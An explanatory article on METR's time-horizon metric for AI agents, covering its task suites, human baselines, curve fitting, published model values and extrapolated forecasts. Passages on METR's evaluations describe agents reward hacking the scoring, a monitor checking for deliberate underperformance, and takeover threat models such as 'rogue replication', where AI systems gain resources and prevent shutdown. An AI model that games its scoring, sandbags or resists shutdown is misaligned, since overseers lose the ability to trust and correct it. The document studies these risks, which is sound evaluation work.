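# AI time horizons: a metric built to forecast, and whether it has become a target

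## How METR measures a time horizon

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act on a computer by running a command, reading the result and going on to the next step. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which its predicted success rate is a chosen level, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

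The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Its staff left another AI safety organisation in 2023 to set it up. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR relies mainly on philanthropic grants, and the large AI companies give it computing credits but no money.

Before METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, nobody had a good way to put very weak and very strong models on one chart. Each test of AI, or benchmark, had its own scale, and models soon reached the top of it. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, no single benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely produce a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR used human working time as a common unit. *Measuring AI Ability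 to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that set out the method, found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR wanted a trend that people could extend into the future. The chart now has a large following among researchers and investors, which raises the question of whether developers have started to work towards the number itself.

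The method assumes that a task that takes people longer is also harder for an AI agent. That is not obvious, since computers easily do some tasks that take people weeks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the paper, offers a reason: agents seem to fail more because they cannot string many steps together than because they lack the knowledge for single steps. The data support the assumption fairly well. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in the models' average success across tasks.

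### Choosing the tasks

METR's first task suite, TH1, held 170 tasks from three sources. METR took 97 of them from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), with lengths from one minute to 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of difficult problems in machine-learning research engineering, each with a fixed length of eight hours. The remaining 66 are "software atomic actions" (SWAA), which are single steps of a developer's work that take a person between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote these so that the suite could measure the abilities of models from before 2023.

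Kwa and colleagues give examples of tasks that take a person from three seconds to eight hours. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and a one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor. Kwa and colleagues think tasks start to resemble small standalone projects of economic value at around one hour.

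The long tasks METR has in mind are like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

Every task in the suite is scored automatically, meaning that a program can check the result without human judgement. This makes hundreds of runs affordable and keeps the scoring the same for every model, but it limits the kinds of work the suite can include. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely come with automatic scoring, and that they often involve other people, scarce resources, changing surroundings and serious consequences for mistakes. Nathan Witkin emphasizes these differences in *Against the METR graph*, calling the tasks contrived and concluding that the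 benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion goes further than its premise, because the suite can still measure how fast agents improve at tidy software tasks, which is the claim the method directly supports. Kwa and colleagues tested part of the worry by rating the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 factors of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. They found that models did worse on the messier tasks of a given length but improved at a similar pace on both the messier and the cleaner ones. All of those tasks had automatic scoring, though, so the comparison could not include the messiest work.

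Developers now train models heavily by reinforcement learning on tasks where the model receives a reward when a program confirms that its answer or work is correct. In a later note for METR on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for this training. To build automatically scored tasks that do not overstate real-world ability at all, METR would in effect have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do, which he considers hard.

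### Timing skilled people

METR defines the length of a task as the time skilled people took to complete it, and calls this time the human baseline. METR hires contractors ("baseliners") who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university in the world's top 100. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

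For TH1, METR used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours of work. Attempts succeeded far more often on the short SWAA tasks (236 of 249, or 95%) than on the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks (286 of 558, or 51%).

METR bases its task times only on people's successful attempts. Where several people completed a task, it takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person needs one hour and another four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average two and a half. Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would make the task times about 25% longer. Leaving out failed attempts also shortens the task times, because someone who gives up after six hours may have shown that the task would take them longer than that. Kwa defends the choice on the grounds that baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to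 the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

Some tasks have no reliable human completion time. In TH1, researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks. For such tasks, METR now uses either an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking the task for faults.

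A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the maintainers of METR's own code on changes that METR needed. The contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. The agents performed as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A two-hour task in the suite is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer, such as a new hire or a freelancer, two hours. An employee who knows the project might need only a fraction of that.

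Witkin also objects to the baseliners, whom he calls an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. The objection is fair for any single horizon, and Kwa concedes that top engineers would have been faster. It matters much less for the trend. If every task length is wrong by the same factor, say because the baseliners were all twice as slow as they should have been, then every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length. This is possible because METR has not timed most of the long tasks. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with the warning that METR may misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if it consistently over- or underestimates the length of long tasks.

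### Running the agents

To test a new model, METR first combines it with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages the loop of action and result. Staff use a small set of practice tasks to choose between scaffolds and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the resulting agent on a separate, larger set of test tasks. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task; *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes new values, now gives the number as six. Each run ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or text output.

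METR then checks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

METR scores each run as a success or a failure. Many tasks allow only those two results. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. For HCAST, the threshold is the score the baseliners were trying to reach, and for RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

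Some tasks are variations on one another and belong to the same family. To keep a large family from dominating the result, METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of nine tasks, each gets a weight of one third, so together they count as three.

### Fitting the curve

METR now has, for each agent, a set of task lengths and the agent's successes and failures at each of them. Success is common on short tasks and rare on long ones. METR fits a logistic curve to these data, a smooth S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

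p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, p(t) is the predicted probability that the agent completes it, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the values of h and b that best match the results. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. (Kwa and colleagues leave the base of the logarithm open; a different base only rescales b.)

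Take an agent with h = 4 hours and b = 0.7. For an 80% chance of success the exponent has to satisfy 0.7 × (log₂ 4 − log₂ t) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Since log₂ 4 is 2, this gives log₂ t ≈ 0.02 and a length of almost exactly one hour. The 80% horizon thus lies about two doublings below the 50% horizon. With this slope, each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success in half:

| Task length | Predicted success |
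|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The example's slope is slightly steeper than those METR finds. Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69.

The 80% horizon is calculated from the same two-parameter curve, not measured separately. Kwa notes that an agent that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the added successes at the long end flatten the curve. If h in the example rose from 4 to 4.5 hours while b fell from 0.7 to 0.55, the 80% horizon would drop from about 60 minutes to about 47, even if the agent did no worse on any short task. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but METR has too few tasks to fit one well and wanted a method that people could easily understand.

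The method borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. Exam statisticians estimate how hard each question is from people's answers. METR instead fixes a task's difficulty in advance, based on how long it takes humans, so that the result comes out in minutes and hours. This requires assuming that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, which is only partly true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, while outside that range the line is close to straight. A model can therefore go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

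METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. To estimate the uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. They trust the trend more than any one point on it, because tasks that take humans equally long differ widely in how hard they are for AI. A suite that happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI will raise all the models' measured horizons together and leave the slope roughly unchanged.

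### From TH1 to TH1.1

By the end of 2025, the best models could complete most of the tasks in TH1. In January 2026, METR published a larger suite, TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST and removed 15, bringing the total to 228. It also changed the description or estimated length of another 53. Most of the tasks it removed or changed were confusing or easy to reward-hack, or had faulty scoring. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

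METR has human baselines for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimates how long people would take on the rest. TH1 had baselines for six of 14. The upper end of the scale, where all the newest models fall, therefore depends far more on judgement than the lower end does.

METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. The move made little difference, although two of the five models METR tested on both, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, did measurably better on Vivaria.

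The new tasks made more of a difference. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, which made the trend line steeper. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes the changes to its lack of a strict rule for selecting tasks, which means the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It judged the new suite better and accepted a small change in what the number measures.

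### The published values

The table gives METR's 50% horizons on TH1.1, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses where available. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps the parameters from taking extreme values. The middle column shows values from January, before the correction, and the right-hand column shows values from after it. Most of these are rounded figures from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder.

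| Model | January 2026, before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | about 4 min |
| o1 | – | about 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min (32–106) | – |
| o3 | 121 min (74–201) | – |
| GPT-5 | 214 min (117–480) | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min (170–729) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 h (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | – | at least 16 h (8.5–55) |

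METR's own estimates of a model's time horizon can vary between publications. For o3, the paper reports about 110 minutes, a later TH1 estimate is 94 minutes, and the TH1.1 estimate is 121 minutes. Each estimate is well within the others' margins of error.

The last row differs from the others because the data set a lower bound on the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, but no useful upper bound. To find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and some longer ones that it usually fails. Metavert notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours, and the suite has hardly any tasks above that length for the model to fail. When METR added the model to its page on May 8, 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR's *february 2026 progress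 report* (2026) had already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated.

How fast horizons double depends on where one starts counting. These are the doubling times that METR published in January 2026, so all of them predate the correction:

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

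The 196-day figure for TH1.1 combines results from two task suites, because METR did not run models from before 2023 on the new suite and used their TH1 values instead. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days in the original paper, using fewer models.

At a doubling time of 196 days, horizons grow about 3.6-fold in a year. At 131 days they grow sevenfold, and at 89 days about seventeenfold. The 89-day figure has the weakest support, since it rests on the fewest models and METR gives no confidence interval for it. It is fairly safe to say that progress has been faster since 2023 than before, but not how much faster. Changing the task suite alone shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 by 20 days.

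In November 2026 METR moved to TH2, a suite with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the suite, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a doubling time of 3.6 months from it.

### What the number does not mean

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a human. The most common mistake is to read them as the time an agent can work on its own. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would work through several drafts. An agent with a four-hour horizon may well finish a four-hour task in much less time. An agent that runs all night may be doing many short tasks, and its horizon could be quite low.

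An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a TH1 horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. The average over the suite is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will complete a particular task.

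The horizon is also specific to the kind of work being measured. The paper first appeared as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and "Software" entered the title later. When METR applied the method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

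An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do a day's work in anyone's job. An experienced employee knows the project in a way that METR's baseliners did not, and most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Jobs also often require higher reliability. Kwa mentions tasks that are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR cannot measure horizons at that level. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with faults in well under 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

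He also warns against assuming that a doubled horizon doubles the share of work that AI can take over. An agent might need help half as often as its predecessor but fail in more complicated ways, so that each failure takes a person longer to fix. Estimating productivity gains from horizons would require knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output, and the suite has no data on these.

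Time horizons can also mislead when used to rank models. Given the margins of error, Kwa sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR's page also leaves out some important releases because METR lacks the staff to test them all. In Kwa's view, the paper's most important results were the slope of the long-run trend and the date at which that trend would reach tasks of one working month. He thought the exact horizon of any one model mattered much less.

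## Why it was built to be extrapolated, and how risk assessments use it

METR wanted its metric to give early warning of what AI models will be able to do. Many leading AI companies have promised to match their safeguards to their models' abilities, and Kwa and colleagues argue that this requires benchmarks that can be used to forecast those abilities as well as measure them. Ordinary benchmarks are poor for forecasting because they cannot measure further progress once models score close to 100%, or as close as mistakes in the questions allow.

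David Rein, one of the paper's authors, had seen this happen to his own work. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, he describes GPQA, a benchmark of roughly doctoral-level science questions that he helped create and that models had already mostly mastered. Because benchmarks shared no scale, researchers had to judge how much harder a later one was, and their judgements differed. Some benchmarks also exaggerate models' weaknesses. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam were filtered to keep questions that the best models of the day got wrong, which biases any comparison with people.

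Task length has no upper limit, so once models can do eight-hour tasks, METR can in principle write 80-hour ones and keep the same scale. Such long tasks are expensive to make, though, and any particular suite will eventually lack tasks long enough to test the newest models. Hours are also a unit that people already understand.

Rein also preferred time to other measures of difficulty because of where models succeed and fail. By 2025, they could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that very few people can, yet they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. A scale based on how few people can solve a problem would rank such a model above almost everyone. METR wanted to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, so it timed people who already had the relevant expertise. Rein calls this an intuition and says the question is still open.

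METR chose to measure time horizons on software tasks mainly because its greatest worry is that AI systems could take over much of AI research and speed up their own development. Programs can also score software tasks easily. Rein adds that AI developers were already concentrating on getting models to do this kind of work, though he considers this the weakest reason. He accepts that METR may therefore overestimate what AI can do in other fields, but he thinks developers could apply the same training methods there if those methods are general.

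### Earlier proposals

Others had suggested rating AI by human working time before METR did so. Kwa and colleagues credit the proposal to Richard Ngo and find similar concepts in two reports from 2020, Joseph Carlsmith's on how much computing power it takes to match the human brain and Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI timelines. They attribute to these reports a framework that relates training compute to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks an AI would have to do to transform society. That horizon length was an assumption in a forecast, and METR turned a similar idea into something it could test.

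Ngo's 2023 proposal is closer to METR's version. He suggested describing an artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the time, t, that its human competitors get, and called it a t-AGI. A one-month AGI would do better on most tasks than most knowledgeable people given a month for each. METR's measure is much less demanding, because an AI with a one-month horizon needs to succeed on only half of the month-long tasks, and METR tests it only on software and research. Kwa and colleagues point out this difference, though they think a system with a one-month horizon might well be capable in other areas too.

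*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a sceptical essay, questions whether human time can serve as a common unit of difficulty. Claude Shannon needed about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard as Shannon's. The essay compares forecasting transformative AI from METR's tasks to forecasting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records.

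One reader replied that METR had found an empirical regularity, much like the scaling laws that relate a model's prediction error to the size of its training run. Those laws are useful although nobody has derived them from first principles. The essay's author answered that scaling laws have more evidence behind them. The reader's argument is persuasive for tasks like those METR has tested, where the time a task takes people predicts AI success fairly well. It offers less support for extending the trend to month-long projects, because the 2025 suite contained none.

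### Why the slope matters more than any single value

This kind of forecast depends on the current horizon and the doubling time, and errors in the doubling time shift the forecast date much more. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 218 days, a model would reach a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, that date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

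This explains why the authors tolerated rough measurements of individual models. Kwa says in his later METR note that it makes no real difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the slope of the long-run trend is about the same. He thinks even timing errors that grew with task length would not change the slope much, because METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

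The slope is less reliable when it is estimated from a short period or from different tasks. For models released in 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on their own suite but about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. They suspect that the time estimates for the easiest SWE-bench tasks were too short, which would understate the weaker models' horizons and overstate the later growth.

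Rein had not expected a steady trend against calendar time, because he thought progress would depend on arbitrary events, such as which company got a good deal on chips. He now sees the trend as closer to an economic regularity, in which competing firms put ever more money and computing power into their models. An extrapolation therefore assumes that both will keep growing, and Rein warns that companies may eventually be unable to pay for ever larger data centres.

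### From two hours to one month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, for two reasons. First, Ngo had argued that a one-month AGI would surpass people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees take about a month to settle in and start being useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn its way around a workplace as a person does. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that such a system would transform society or be able to cause a catastrophe, even if it succeeded only half the time.

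The calculation is simple. If the horizon today is h hours and it doubles every D months, it reaches 167 hours after

D × log₂(167 / h) months.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Reaching 167 hours would take a 91-fold increase, or about 6.5 doublings. The table shows when that would happen at doubling times of seven and four months, and how the date changes if METR overestimated o3's horizon.

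| o3's true horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 110 minutes, as measured | February 2029 | June 2027 |
| 55 minutes | September 2029 | October 2027 |
| 11 minutes | January 2031 | July 2028 |

With the measured horizon as the starting point, doubling times of four and seven months give dates about 20 months apart. Even if the measured horizon is ten times too long, the four-month trend from the corrected horizon gives an earlier date than the seven-month trend from the measured one.

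The paper's own central estimate is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only models from 2024 and 2025, Kwa and colleagues got much earlier dates, with half the probability in late 2026 or 2027, but they had little confidence in a trend based on seven models. The intervals account only for noise in the data and some choices of method. Most of the authors' uncertainty was about whether the trend would continue and whether results on the suite would carry over to real work.

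They expected some changes to speed up the trend and others to slow it. Companies had begun to train models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions, which might keep horizons growing quickly or might be a one-time gain. Computing power for training had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and nobody knew whether companies could manage several more such increases. The researchers also thought it likely that AI would do a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time needed to reach a one-month horizon.

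### How METR turns the trend into a risk judgement

METR used the trend in its assessment of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR wanted to judge whether GPT-5 or near-future models posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. It had an AI monitor read the model's written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose, and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about the model's training. METR concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it had examined.

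In its November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered two developments that could lead to AI taking control from humans. One was AI research automation, in which AI speeds up researchers more than tenfold or otherwise sets off a rapid rise in capabilities. The other was "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire the resources to run independently of people and prevent people from shutting them down. Both could happen inside a company before it releases a model, so testing only the released model would come too late. METR therefore tried to put an upper limit on the capabilities OpenAI might develop over the following six months.

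METR first checked whether the new model fitted the trend. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. That was slightly above GPT-5's horizon and between the values that the seven-month and four-month trends predicted. METR also checked whether it might have underestimated the model. The horizon rose to 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted runs with cheating as successes, and to 3 hours 28 minutes when it left out seven faulty tasks. Neither change was large enough to affect the conclusion.

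METR resampled its data many times. Each resample gave a plausible horizon for the new model and a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models, which METR used to project future horizons. It started the projections somewhat before the release date because OpenAI might already have been using similarly capable models internally. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which only one in 40 exceeded. This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give a horizon below 20 hours.

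The trend doesn't show whether a 20-hour horizon would be dangerous, so for this last step METR relied on what it knew of existing agents. A model with such a horizon would still fail at least half the time on tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. Its 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long. Agents also did worse in real life than on benchmarks. Models that could solve hour-long programming problems made disastrous mistakes when they had to stock a vending machine or organize a party. To speed up research tenfold, AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision. METR reasoned that, at least in some areas, people need more than a tenth of the time it takes to write code just to check and correct it.

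METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's models over the next six months was very low if the trend held. It could not rule out a sudden break, for example after an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. It also noted that it had been making projections for only about eight months.

The conclusion also rests partly on trust. OpenAI assured METR that it had not trained the model in ways that would make the results misleading, and it gave METR confidential information relevant to the 20-hour limit. METR did not independently verify these statements, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. The safety margin was not very wide either, since Kwa and colleagues had expected AI to do substantial AI research at horizons of "tens of hours", not far above 20.

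### What the 2025 forecast got right

Enough later measurements now exist to test the forecast. The next table again starts from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and compares the time horizons predicted by each doubling time with METR's estimates for the best models. The last estimate comes from the TH2 suite and is taken from Faisal, who cites a report by The Information.

| Month | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Estimate |
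|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2.7 h | 3.7 h | GPT-5: about 3 h |
| February 2026 | 4.9 h | 10.4 h | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 h (5–66) |
| May 2026 | 6.6 h | 17.4 h | Claude Mythos Preview (early): at least 16 h (8.5–55) |
| November 2026 | 12 h | 49 h | GPT-6 Astra: about a working week |

The paper's headline seven-month trend turned out too slow. By May 2026, even the lower end of METR's confidence interval was above its projection. This comparison favors the seven-month trend because it starts from o3, which was already above the long-run line. The four-month trend, which the authors had mentioned as a possibility but did not trust, has been much closer. Some of the difference may come from the change to TH1.1, which raised the horizons of several newer models.

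Rein recalls that his colleague Ben West drew the first version of the chart in December 2024 using only that year's models, and that the models' time horizons doubled about every four months. METR then added older models to see how far back the trend went, and the average doubling time over the longer period was seven months. By September 2025, Rein thought the four-month trend had been the better predictor since the paper's publication, although he called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate lines to ten or 15 data points.

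METR's worst case for OpenAI also held up reasonably well, as far as the published values show. Lee writes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was twice that for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which puts GPT-5.2 at about six hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was just below the worst-case limit of 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, published in May, was above it. METR made the projection only for OpenAI, so these results do not contradict it, but they show that another company could reach that level at about the same time. An assessment of one developer is therefore a poor guide to what the whole industry might produce.

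### Exponential growth or something faster

If the doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four, the trend may have sped up once, around 2024, and then continued at a new steady rate. Or growth may be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The two patterns look alike over a year or two but lead to very different forecasts.

An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off, because it has seen no sign of levelling off. Without such a sign, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

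*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 update, argues that the fast growth since 2024 is temporary. It estimates that growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold, and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power, so the commentary expected a return to the slower trend in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026, METR's results showed no such slowdown and no clear sign of further acceleration. The doubling time on TH2 was 3.6 months, close to the commentary's estimate of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025.

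The main theoretical argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AGI able to succeed at least half the time on every task human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite 50% horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such a system, growth must have been faster than exponential at some point before that. Kwa considers this a good argument, but it doesn't show when growth will become faster than exponential.

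A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let the first doubling take D months and each later one r times as long as the one before it. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months.

If r is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into D / (1 − r) months. The table again starts from o3's horizon in April 2025 and assumes the first doubling takes four months.

| Each doubling takes | Horizon after one year | One-month horizon | Infinite horizon |
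|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the last (r = 1) | 14.7 h | June 2027 | Never |
| 5% less time (r = 0.95) | 16.5 h | March 2027 | December 2031 |
| 10% less time (r = 0.9) | 19.2 h | December 2026 | August 2028 |

After a year, the horizons in the first and last rows differ by about 30%. METR's margins of error are much wider, so a year of measurements would not be enough to distinguish the two curves. The curves reach a one-month horizon about six months apart, but only one of them reaches infinity, in 2028.

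The best-known forecasts based on METR's data face the same difficulty. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI soon automates its own development, used the time horizon as the main input for its timeline, according to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*. The essay estimates that the scenario reached millions of people and says the Vice President of the United States was among them. The AI Futures Project still thinks highly of the metric, and Witkin quotes it as calling METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

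Its later forecasting model has a setting called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", which controls how far growth departs from a steady exponential. One of the model's forecasts is when the first "Automated Coder", an AI able to take over programming work, will appear. Kwa notes that changing this setting can move that date between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to show which value is right. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) mentions that one of its own researchers published a simplified version of such a model, which estimates when AI research will be almost fully automated.

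Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean for an AI. It might be able to do a three-year project with the feedback an employee gets from a manager, or it might have to do the entire job alone. The tasks he was working with involve no interaction with a person, so results on them cannot show which meaning applies. Forecasters who extend the trend line to years therefore have to supply a definition that METR's measurements do not provide.

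The more direct reason to expect acceleration is that AI now helps build AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), thezvi considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The estimate drew partly on unreleased Anthropic models, so a chart of public models may show the acceleration late.

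Others doubt that the recent jumps in the horizon reflect a real change of pace. After the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Rein himself urged people to take METR's warnings about noise literally. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the model's 80% horizon was roughly on the existing trend, while its 50% horizon was well above it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes a similar point about Claude Mythos Preview, which was close to trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

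Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed there at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart had implied.

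## Theory: how a forecast can turn into a target

Extending a trend line normally assumes that publishing the line does not affect what it tracks. That assumption is doubtful for time horizons, because the companies that build the models and the investors who fund them look at METR's chart. They could respond to it in three ways.

Developers may train their models on tasks similar to those in METR's suite, which would make measured horizons grow faster than the models' ability to do other work. Suppose real ability doubles every seven months, and a year of such training doubles the measured horizon one extra time. The measured horizon doubles about 2.7 times that year, or once every 4.4 months. A forecaster who extended that pace would overestimate future growth, because the extra doubling happens only once.

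Companies may also redirect effort to long tasks because METR has made them a prominent measure of progress. They might assign more staff to agents or use more computing power to train them. The models then get better at long tasks and the horizon remains a good measure, but some of the improvement would not have happened without METR's chart.

Companies may also use the forecast to plan. If managers expect competitors' time horizons to double every seven months, they may set budgets and release dates so that their own models keep up, and those decisions then help produce the growth that was forecast.

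Redirecting effort and planning to the line can look alike, but only the second depends on the published number. If companies plan to the line, progress is faster when METR forecasts a doubling time of four months than when it forecasts ten, whereas if they respond only to the prominence of long tasks, progress speeds up equally under either forecast.

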